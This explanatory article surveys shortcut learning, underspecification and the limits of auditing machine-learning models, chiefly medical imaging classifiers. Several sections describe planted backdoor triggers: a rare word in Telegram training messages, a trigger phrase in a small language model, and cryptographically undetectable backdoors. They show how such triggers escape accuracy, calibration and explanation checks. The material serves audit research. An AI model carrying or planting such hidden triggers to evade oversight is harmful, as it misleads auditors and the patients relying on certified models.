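Checking calibration by group doesn't reveal which model has the problem. Suppose the lesion and the tag are independent of each other among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it. In the first hospital, 94% of patients with both cues then have the disease, compared with 50% of those with only one and 6% of those with neither. An auditor who divides model B's high scores by whether there is a lesion finds disease rates of 94% and 50%. Dividing model A's high scores by whether there is a tag gives the same two rates. The numbers are symmetrical, and only someone who knows what a lesion and a tag are can tell the models apart. (The next section gives a general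 proof.)

### Why training rewards shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training examples, so the model can come to rely on any cue that lowers that error. To illustrate this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

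At least three rules fit the training pictures. A model could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would choose shape, but nothing in the data favours it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore sort decision rules into nested sets. Some of the possible rules fit the training data, some of those also fit new data of the same kind, and fewer still keep working when the data change. An ordinary test set can't distinguish the rules that keep working from those that only fit data of the same kind, because developers usually split it off at random from the same collection as the training data.

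Using the shortcut often improves a model's test score. In the scan example, a third model could use both cues and predict 94%, 50% or 6%. Its Brier score at the first hospital would be 0.118, better than model A's 0.16, so a developer choosing by test score would select it. At the second hospital its Brier score would rise to 0.215, while model A's would stay at 0.16.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call it a structural failure when the best possible model for the test data has to use a misleading cue. They mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the picture doesn't show, so they improve predictions on old pictures, but a lesion that no doctor has assessed won't have them.

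Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the tag would still predict the disease in a million scans from the first hospital.

### The horse classifier

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers that both did very well on the collection's test images. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises local patterns in an image. For each prediction, they computed a heatmap marking the pixels that contributed most.

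For pictures of horses, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text naming their source. Other kinds of picture rarely had this text. When the researchers cut it out, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the text onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

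The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the text helped on both, and its link with horses had long gone unnoticed. The neural network had a shortcut of its own. The developers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network used that padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object, and found it only with a program that grouped similar heatmaps. A model that uses the right features for one class can still rely on a shortcut for another.

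### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In medicine, some shortcuts are traces of treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A model can then get many cases right by recognising the drain. A diagnosis is least useful for these patients, because a doctor has already made it.

A 2020 study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an AUC of 0.87 for one such model overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with new models trained on up to 24,000 images from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. It tested them on CheXpert and on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each test set had 300 images with a collapsed lung and 300 without, and no image without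 a collapsed lung showed a drain.

| Images with a collapsed lung | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with a drain | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The middle row shows the kind of figure an ordinary audit would report, and it overstates how well the model finds an untreated collapsed lung. Training on 24,000 images instead of 4,000 raised every AUC but narrowed the gap between the top and bottom rows only from 10 points to 8 on CheXpert, and from 17 to 16 on the NIH images.

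The comparison doesn't fully isolate the drain's effect, because patients with drains may differ in other ways that make their images easier to classify. Erasing the drain from an image and running the model again would be a more direct test.

### Covid-19 X-rays

Early in the covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network to find out what it relied on. Many of the published models had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so a model could separate the sick from the healthy by any difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering.

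The researchers assembled two datasets. The first followed the published method, with 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital and 408 positive ones from scientific publications and websites. The second, meant to be cleaner, had 96,270 negative images from a hospital in Valencia and 1,596 positive ones from the same regional hospital system. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new images from both.

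On new images from their own dataset, the networks had AUCs of 0.99 or higher. On the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70. Chance is 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their ability to rank patients better than chance. The cleaner dataset did not prevent the problem. In the Valencia data, 58% of the positive images but only 5% of the negative ones were taken from front to back, a view common with portable bedside machines.

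DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models lost as much performance on external images, and so did the original networks when the researchers counted those images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19 on them.

They then edited individual images. X-rays carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. They swapped these letters between an image of a patient with covid-19 and an image of a patient without it. The network's estimated probability of the disease rose from about one in a million to 50% for the patient without covid-19, and fell from nearly 100% to 99% for the patient with it. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size generally had much smaller effects. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied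 the odds of disease by more than 600.

External validation caught these models, but it wouldn't catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in images from new hospitals. If men have covid-19 more often than women in both datasets, a model that detects sex will do better than chance in both. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the rest depended on shortcuts that also work at new hospitals.

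Later work supports their advice to look at how a dataset was made. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a test of four collections of covid-19 X-rays, using classifiers designed to respond to a single cue. In COVIDx, an early open collection compiled by computer scientists, image sharpness and contrast alone helped separate positive from negative images. The other three collections, curated by medical professionals, had neither shortcut, though they could still have others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of imaging models fit for clinical use that a review found one year into the pandemic.

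### Shortcuts in foundation models

Recent papers describe more of these shortcuts. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) mentions models that used heart monitor cables as a sign of atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists the make of an MRI scanner and the site where an X-ray was taken as other examples. It also notes that networks can exploit patterns people can't see, which an expert checking the images for suspicious marks will miss.

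Many recent medical models start from a foundation model, a large network that one developer trains on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 such models for pathology, which analyse microscope images of tissue. The study used 99,392 small images of 28 kinds of tissue from 34 medical centres. Several models represented images from the same centre as more alike than images of the same kind of tissue.

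The 2026 review cautions that a model may encode which hospital an image came from without using that fact in its predictions. To show that a model relies on this cue, a researcher has to change the cue, break its link with the outcome, or compare the same tissue under different conditions. In a similar test, Kömen and colleagues deliberately varied how strongly the centre was linked to the label, and found that more access to such technical cues went with more errors. Anyone who adapts one of these foundation models may therefore acquire a shortcut that did not come from their own data.

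### Visual tests that models pass without the images

Developers test general-purpose AI models that accept text and images by asking them questions about pictures or video, and cite the models' accuracy as evidence that they understand images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave six such tests, three medical and three general, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, once with the images and once without. They didn't tell the models that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images, and they kept the most on the medical tests. Some of this accuracy is luck, since guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right.

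The researchers also trained a small language model that cannot process images. It had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the large commercial models. They trained it on the public questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays supposedly showed, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. An auditor who checked the accuracy and the explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the model had never received an image.

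Test designers often look for flawed questions by telling a model that there is no image and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when Asadi and colleagues simply left the image out, so this check misses some questions that a model can answer from the text. Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of the questions in each of three tests. On one test of microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

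That drop exaggerates the problem. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so 15.4% is below chance. The filter had kept the questions on which the text led the models to a wrong answer. It had also removed questions that a model got right by luck or could also have answered from the image.

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, because its experiments changed one cue at a time. They began by testing 13 configurations of open models on six sets of medical questions. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. The accuracy without the image doesn't all come from shortcuts, since a patient's history is a proper basis for a diagnosis, but the accuracy with only the options is harder to defend.

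In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. The researchers had an AI model rewrite options to remove this difference without changing the correct answer. Average accuracy across 17 configurations fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options slightly less often, which suggests that the rewriting had not just made the questions harder in general. Experts judged 142 of 150 sampled rewrites of this and similar kinds to be medically valid.

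Wang and colleagues erased arrows, circles and similar hints from 200 images. Some models had often mentioned the hints in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them. Other models lost up to about 4 points. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of what it relies on.

### Underspecification

In the scan example, the training data favoured a model that used both the tag and the lesion. Sometimes the data favour neither cue over the other, and chance determines which one the model uses. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ in how they reach their predictions.

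Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

The early data therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. Infections grow by about 0.2 per infected person per day with either β = 0.3 and D = 10 or β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first version and about 4.5% in the second. The fitting program's starting values can determine which version a forecaster gets.

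To see whether large neural networks have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained each one repeatedly on the same data. In most experiments they changed only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. They confirmed that the resulting models scored nearly the same on ordinary test data, then ran stress tests, which probe a model with inputs chosen to reveal how it works.

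| Task | Versions trained | Ordinary test data | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Recognising objects (BiT, a larger network) | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
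| Judging how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in an occupation: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Finding whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in an occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The last two rows concern BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentence test measures, for example, how much closer the model rates "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", then compares these differences across occupations with US employment statistics. Some versions of BERT relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and their ordinary test scores barely indicated which ones.

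The drop that all versions shared on pixelated images, from 76% to 20%, is far larger than the differences between them, and underspecification explains only those differences. Still, a developer who trained several versions and kept the one with the best ordinary test score could not be sure of getting one of the more robust ones.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample does not fully explain the difference. Two versions had almost the same calibration curves on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new camera. An auditor who checked calibration separately for each familiar camera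 would not have been able to distinguish them.

The results were weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy within some skin types varied more between versions than its overall accuracy did, but the variation seemed unlikely to be due to chance for only one type, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

They also studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using data on 703,782 US patients. They trained 15 versions by combining five random seeds with three kinds of network unit. On ordinary test data, the versions scored only between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the main performance measure. For the stress test, they shifted the time of day of every record entry and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed also changed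 their decisions to different extents, and mostly for different patients or at different times.

Underspecification affects linear models as well as neural networks. People inherit many genetic variants together, so a developer of a genetic risk score can often choose between several variants that predict almost equally well. The researchers built 1,000 linear scores for eye pressure from different choices of variants, using mostly British data. The scores did about equally well on new British participants, but their performance varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

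A certificate therefore applies to one trained model, not to the training procedure that produced it. If a developer retrains the model on the same data with the same code, the new version needs its own stress tests, even if its AUC and calibration haven't changed.

Underspecification also has an advantage, because when many models do equally well, a developer may be able to remove a doubtful cue without lowering test performance. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a version of the kidney model without the time of day, it performed just as well on ordinary test data. Where the failure is structural, as with the ink marks, removing the cue does lower the test score, and an auditor who compares models only by that score will prefer the worse model, which still uses the cue.

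### When is a shortcut a defect?

Model B does no harm at the first hospital as long as staff keep sending the same kinds of patient to the same scanner. How far it can be trusted elsewhere depends on how much of that link remains. Suppose the tag is still present in half the scans, and the disease rate is 0.5 + d with the tag and 0.5 − d without it. The model's accuracy is then 0.5 + d, and

Brier score = (0.3 − d)² + 0.25 − d² = 0.34 − 0.6d

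In the audit data, d is 0.3 and the score is 0.16. At d = 0.15 the score rises to 0.25, no better than predicting 50% for everyone. So without recalibration, the model beats that forecast only where more than 65% of patients with the tag have the disease. The audit data can't show whether this will hold, because it depends on how each hospital assigns patients to scanners. The auditor has to ask the staff how they do this.

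Many useful predictors are no closer to the biology of a disease than the tag is. In the kidney study, the time of a blood test gives information about the patient because staff order extra tests for people they are worried about, but it also depends on staffing and the timing of ward rounds. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that whether relying on such patterns causes trouble depends on how stable they are where the hospital uses the model.

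A cue can also be a shortcut in one case and proper evidence in another. Wang and colleagues point out that a question may be about the chest tube itself. A chest tube is also a reasonable cue for a program that sorts old X-rays for research, but a bad one for a program that alerts doctors to new cases. Geirhos and colleagues accept that people judge which solution counts as intended. They add that agreement with human reasoning isn't always the goal, since in medicine people may want a model to do better than doctors. An unfamiliar cue is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but not enough on its own to reject it.

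Removing every suspicious cue would also do damage. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to ignore a factor such as the hospital or a patient's demographic group can remove a shortcut, suppress a real difference between patients, or both. The diabetes model in the previous section underestimated the risk of Asian Americans because it left out race.

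Stability isn't enough either if people will use the score to change patients' care. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described models trained on the records of pneumonia patients in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A model that gave them a low risk could be well calibrated, even when checked only on patients with asthma, and could stay so as long as doctors kept treating them this way. A hospital could use it to forecast how many of its pneumonia patients would die under current care. But if the hospital used the same score to decide whom to send home, it would take intensive care away from the patients whose low risk depended on it.

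## Can it be proved that measures on test data miss such defects?

In the scan example, the lesion model and the tag model had the same accuracy, AUC and calibration, but they gave different scores to many of the same patients, so an auditor could see that they disagreed. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves the stronger result that two models can give the same score to every case in the audit data and still behave very differently in deployment.

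### What the theorem says

The theorem covers every prediction-side check, meaning any quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of features, outcomes and scores, (X, Y, f(X)), in the audit data. Accuracy, AUC, the Brier score and ECE fit this definition. So does calibration within groups, because X includes the features that define the groups. The definition also includes conformal coverage. A conformal method gives each case a set of possible outcomes, built to contain the actual outcome in, say, 90% of cases, and coverage is the share of cases in which it does.

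The theorem compares a reliable model f with a compromised model f′. For any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½, there are two such models, an audit population and a deployment population such that:

1. every prediction-side check gives the same result for f and f′ in the audit population;
2. f has an explanation fidelity of 1, and f′ has one of at most 1 − β;
3. in the deployment population, f′ is less accurate than f by at least γ.

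Explanation fidelity measures how closely a model's use of its inputs matches that of a trusted reference. To compute it, the auditor finds how strongly the score responds to a small change in each input, ignores the sign, and averages over a set of reference cases. These averages form the model's sensitivity profile φ. If φ₀ is the reference profile, then

fidelity = φ · φ₀ / (|φ| |φ₀|)

Fidelity is 1 if the model relies on its inputs in the same proportions as the reference, and 0 if the two rely on no input in common. In the theorem, the reference is f itself, so f has a fidelity of 1 by definition.

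### The proof

The proof needs an input that is zero for every case in the audit data. Suppose a hospital's records have a field v that is 1 for patients transferred from another hospital and 0 for everyone else, and that the hospital accepted no transfers during the audit period. Model f is a logistic regression that ignores v. Model f′ has the same weights as f, plus a weight W on v. If s(x) is the log odds that f gives to patient x, then f′ gives

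s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

In the audit data v is always 0, so the added term is 0 and both models give every patient the same score. The features, outcomes and scores are identical for the two models, and so is anything an auditor could compute from them. This proves the first claim. More data from the same period would not help, since v would be 0 there too.

For the second claim, the two profiles differ only in the entry for v, which is 0 for f and W for f′. If |w| is the length of the vector of the other weights, the fidelity of f′ is |w| / √(|w|² + W²). Setting W to 1.73 times |w| lowers the fidelity to 0.5, and a large enough W brings it arbitrarily close to zero.

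For the third claim, suppose the hospital starts to accept transfers, and that a transfer has no bearing on the outcome. With W = 8, model f′ multiplies the odds for a transferred patient by about 3,000, so a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 99.7%. At a threshold of one half, f′ predicts the outcome for nearly every transferred patient. If all patients are transfers, half of them have the outcome, and f is almost always right, then accuracy is close to 100% for f and about 50% for f′. The gap is smaller with fewer transfers, so any γ below one half is possible.

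Shakhovska and colleagues add the corollary that no test using a model's scores on the audit data can tell f from f′ better than chance, whatever the statistic or sample size. The data look the same whichever model the auditor receives, so a test that raises an alarm for 5% of reliable models also raises one for 5% of compromised models.

If v never varies, the data contain no information about how a model responds to v. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose two models agree on everything an auditor could observe but respond differently to a share d of the possible changes to the inputs. An auditor who only observes has to describe both models in the same way, however many observations they make, so for at least one model the description must be wrong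 about at least d/2 of the changes.

### Inputs that are nearly always zero

Few inputs are exactly zero in every record, so Shakhovska and colleagues also consider an input whose variance in the audit data is at most ε². A field that is 1 in a share p of cases and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so ε = 0.1 corresponds to a field that is 1 in about 1% of cases. They state that the difference between f and f′ on every prediction-side check approaches zero as ε does, while the fidelity gap and the harm in deployment remain. In their simulation, the two models' coverage differed by less than 0.005 for ε up to 0.1, the accuracy gap grew in proportion to ε, and the fidelity gap stayed near 0.4.

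The claim is right for measures that average over all cases. Two models that disagree about 1% of patients cannot differ by more than one percentage point in accuracy. But the claim fails for calibration among transferred patients, which is also a prediction-side check, because the error there is just as large when transfers are rare. With 20,000 patients, 1% of them transferred, an auditor who looked at the 200 transferred patients would find predicted risks close to 100% and a far lower rate of actual outcomes.

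So once the input varies at all, detection depends on sample size and on looking at the right group. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if a share ε of the audit cases set off the hidden behaviour, an auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε random cases to have a probability of 1 − η of drawing at least one of them. For a trigger found in one case in 1,000, a 95% chance requires 2,996 cases. A single odd prediction proves little, however. Modenesi and colleagues set a minimum of 100 cases for testing a pocket, and collecting that many cases with the trigger would take about 100,000 random cases.

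Srivastava also bounds the error in an auditor's estimate of how a model will perform in deployment. Let δ be the share of deployment cases that contain the trigger, L the extra loss on each of them, and m the number of audit cases. For either the safe model or the unsafe one, any estimate is wrong on average by at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If the trigger occurs in one in 10,000 audit cases but 20% of deployment cases, and every triggered case adds an error, an audit of 1,000 cases leaves an average error of at least 4.5 percentage points.

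### The experiments

Shakhovska and colleagues first checked the theorem on simulated data. They fitted a logistic model with five informative inputs, added a column of zeros, and gave the compromised copy a weight of 8 on that column.

| | Reliable model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal coverage, audit data | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Accuracy, audit data | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Calibration error, audit data | 0.020 | 0.020 |
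| Explanation fidelity | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy in deployment | 0.824 | 0.409 |

An accuracy of 41% is worse than tossing a coin. It is about what we would expect if, in the deployment data, the extra input was 1 for the cases without the outcome and those cases made up half the total. The theorem guarantees this kind of result, so the simulation confirms the derivation but adds no evidence about real models.

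A more realistic test used 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. The model had to predict from a message's text whether readers would forward it widely. A simulated attacker adds a rare word to some of the widely forwarded training messages, so that the model learns to treat the word as a sign of popularity. In deployment, the attacker adds the same word to other messages to make the model rate them as popular. Profile drift in the table is one minus fidelity, measured against a model trained without the attack.

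| Share of popular training messages with the word | Accuracy | Coverage | Profile drift | Unpopular messages rated popular once they contain the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 0.899 | 0.098 | 27.9% |
| 15% | 75.2% | 0.894 | 0.105 | 66.1% |
| 35% | 78.5% | 0.896 | 0.120 | 76.8% |
| 60% | 82.3% | 0.893 | 0.150 | 84.1% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 0.899 | 0.177 | 88.4% |

Accuracy rose because the test messages also contained the planted word, which made the task easier. In the theorem, by contrast, the audit data never contain the cue. A control that matched the theorem used clean messages for calibration and testing. The attack's success rate rose from 24% to 89%, while coverage fell only from 0.90 to 0.89.

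Accuracy tracked the attack as closely as profile drift, which Shakhovska and colleagues call the only measure that tracked it. Over the same five rows, attack success has a correlation of 0.79 with profile drift and 0.80 with accuracy. Accuracy misleads because an auditor would welcome its rise.

More seriously, all of these models would have passed the explanation check. The researchers set the limit for drift at 0.20, and the strongest attack reached only 0.177. When the word appeared in 15% of popular messages, the attack succeeded two times in three, but drift had barely changed. Models that nobody had attacked failed the check if they had little training data. Their drift was 0.24 with 1,200 training messages and 0.33 with 300.

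The last test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on the same task. The researchers planted a trigger phrase in the training texts of one class and audited the model on clean texts. Coverage stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 at every attack strength. The attack's success rate rose from 39% without any planting to 99% when a fifth of that class's training texts contained the phrase. The explanation check also missed the defect, because it estimated each word's contribution to the model's answers only on texts without the phrase. Drift was also at or above the limit in models that nobody had attacked. The researchers ran each attack strength only once and describe the test as a boundary case, but it shows that access to a model's internals may not be enough if the auditor examines them only on ordinary inputs.

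### How common are such models?

The theorem proves that such pairs of models exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues explicitly do not claim that deployed models typically contain an input like v. Ordinary training would rarely give such an input a weight as large as 8. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives an always-zero input a weight of exactly zero, because any other value raises the penalty without improving the fit. In a neural network without such a penalty, the weight keeps its random starting value, because training adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Versions trained from different random seeds can therefore respond differently to v, which is a small case of underspecification. A large weight would normally require sabotage or training data in which v varied.

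Khanzadeh and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce a similar result when two cues always go together. Each of their images contains three handwritten digits. The first digit selects one of the other two, and the correct answer is "yes" if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, high digits were close to red and low digits close to green, so a colour rule and a shape rule always gave the same answer. Standard image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but they had learned to use colour. When the researchers edited one digit, the networks' answers differed from those of the shape rule on 26% of the edits, as often as the colour rule's answers do.

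That result depends on the cues being perfectly correlated. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the disagreement fell to 3% with enough training images. Auditors who suspect a shortcut can therefore learn a lot from a modest number of cases in which the two cues do not match.

The labels "reliable" and "compromised" also depend on an assumption about deployment. In the hospital example, f is the better model because a transfer is unrelated to the outcome. If transferred patients were much sicker, f would underestimate their risk and f′ might be closer to the truth. As with the lesion and the tag, even an auditor who can see the weights needs to know what a transfer means for a patient to tell which model is better.

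### Auditors who choose their own inputs

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that auditors cannot certify a model against this kind of failure before deployment if they can't see its weights or internal computations, as with many commercial services. They recommend giving auditors access to the model's structure, for example through audits at the vendor's premises or weights deposited with a third party.

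This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which applies only to auditors confined to the cases in the audit data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to submit any input and observe the output. An auditor with that access could enter the same patient twice, once with v = 0 and once with v = 1, and see the score jump from 10% to 99.7%. For a logistic model with d inputs, d + 1 well-chosen queries reveal every weight and therefore the whole sensitivity profile.

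Queries are less useful if the auditor doesn't know what to try. A program can test all 780 pairs of fields in a hospital record with 40 yes-or-no fields, but nobody can test every phrase that might trigger a language model. Srivastava analyses the worst case, in which the trigger is a random set of inputs. Every query has the same small probability ε of hitting it, however the auditor chooses, so m queries find the trigger with probability at most mε. If the trigger contains one in every million inputs, 1,000 queries find it at most 0.1% of the time.

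That worst case should do little harm, because a randomly placed trigger is on average as rare in deployment as in testing. A trigger can be common in deployment and still escape every feasible search only if someone knows a secret that the auditor doesn't. Srivastava proves that this is possible under a cryptographic assumption, but the proof concerns deliberate sabotage. When a hospital is about to start accepting transfers, by contrast, its staff can tell the auditor which field will change.

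Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a systematic way to choose queries. Their procedure starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observed data. It finds an edit on which two candidates disagree, tests that edit on the real network, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining candidates agree on every edit up to a chosen size. If the true model was among the starting candidates, the remaining ones must also agree with the network on all of those edits.

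They tested this on 18 networks trained on the coloured digits. For 15 of them, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, and the total size of its edits was about an eighth of that for random probing. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the candidates included the true model. The networks were easier to audit than most because the researchers had built them with a single internal unit for each digit.

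The proviso matters because the other three networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. When the auditor could also change the value of that unit, 97% of the runs in one setting ended in a false certificate, with no sign that anything was wrong. The candidates all agreed with one another, so the procedure never tested the assumption they shared. Twenty extra random tests exposed 69% of the false certificates.

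### The need for a reference profile

The explanation check of Shakhovska and colleagues compares a model with a reference profile, so it needs a model somebody already trusts. In their experiments, the reference came from a version trained on clean data. A hospital buying its first risk model has no trusted model to compare it with. And if the reference model relies on a shortcut, a faithful copy of it gets a perfect score.

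The check can also flag differences that don't matter. Suppose a record gives each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, with both columns rescaled to the same range. The reference model uses only the first column, and a new model uses only the second, in the same way. Their profiles have nothing in common and fidelity is 0, although the models agree about every patient whose two recorded weights are consistent. Comparing profiles shows that two models compute their scores differently, but the auditor still has to work out whether the difference could hurt anyone.

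### What each level of access adds

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) formally describe how an auditor's power grows with access. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's own probabilities. The program passes if the board can't tell which it received. With the least access, the board sees only the files and outcomes. With more, it may also see the program's predictions for those patients, query the program about any patient, or read the code.

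The table uses a similar order, with training data added. Each row assumes the access in the rows above it.

| What the auditor has | What it adds | What it reveals about an always-zero input |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and outcomes | Accuracy, AUC, Brier score and overall calibration | Nothing |
| Features | Calibration within groups and a lower bound on grouping loss | That the input never varies |
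| Free queries | The model's response to cases outside the audit data | The response, if the auditor thinks of changing the input |
| Model internals | Weights, and a guided search for inputs that change the score | The weight, in a simple model |
| Training data and procedure | The likely origin of a cue | Whether the input varied in training |

Features are more useful here than the theorem suggests, because they show that the audit never tested v, even though they can't show how a model responds to it. The auditor can then restrict the certificate to patients who were not transferred, and the hospital can have its software refuse to score transferred patients. This is harder when each value is common on its own and only a particular combination is missing.

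Dwork and colleagues prove that a program passes the board's test with features and predictions if, and essentially only if, it is multicalibrated for a matching family of groups. Under standard assumptions about which calculations are hard, a board with the same computing power can apply much stronger tests if it can query the program freely. It can use the program's answers about easier cases to work out what the program should answer about a harder one. Dwork and colleagues regard this as the first scientific support for the demand that auditors get query access as well as past predictions. The result assumes that all outcomes come from one population, so it doesn't cover a change like the arrival of transferred patients. Even a program that passes when the board can read its code may not give the true probabilities.

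Model internals help an auditor decide which inputs to try. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that access to weights and gradients lets auditors attack a model more strongly, interpret how it works more thoroughly, and train it further to see what it can be made to do. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would move the score most, so the auditor doesn't have to guess.

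Training data can show where a shortcut came from. In the Telegram experiment, an auditor with the training messages could have searched for words that appeared only in popular ones. The training procedure can reveal problems too. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, which around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who saw the weights early on could have asked the company to justify them.

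Because of underspecification, an auditor who has the data and the procedure still needs access to the finished model. Cen and Alur therefore treat being able to query the model freely as the minimum for a meaningful audit, though they accept that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state what access they had, because a clean result from queries alone is weaker evidence than one from an audit that also covered the weights and the training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even an auditor who can inspect a whole model and its training data may be unable to detect a deliberately planted defect.

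## What if the recorded outcome or the test data are faulty?

All the measures described so far compare predictions with recorded outcomes. If the training data and the audit data contain the same fault, a model that reproduces the fault scores better in the audit than one that avoids it.

Suppose a hospital's 1,000 patients fall into two groups of 500, and 40% of each group develop a disease within a year. Doctors diagnose every case in the first group but only 60% of the cases in the second, whose members see a doctor less often. The records therefore show rates of 40% and 24%. One model predicts these recorded rates, and another predicts the true risk of 40% for everyone.

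| | Predicts 40% and 24% | Predicts 40% for everyone |
|---|---|---|
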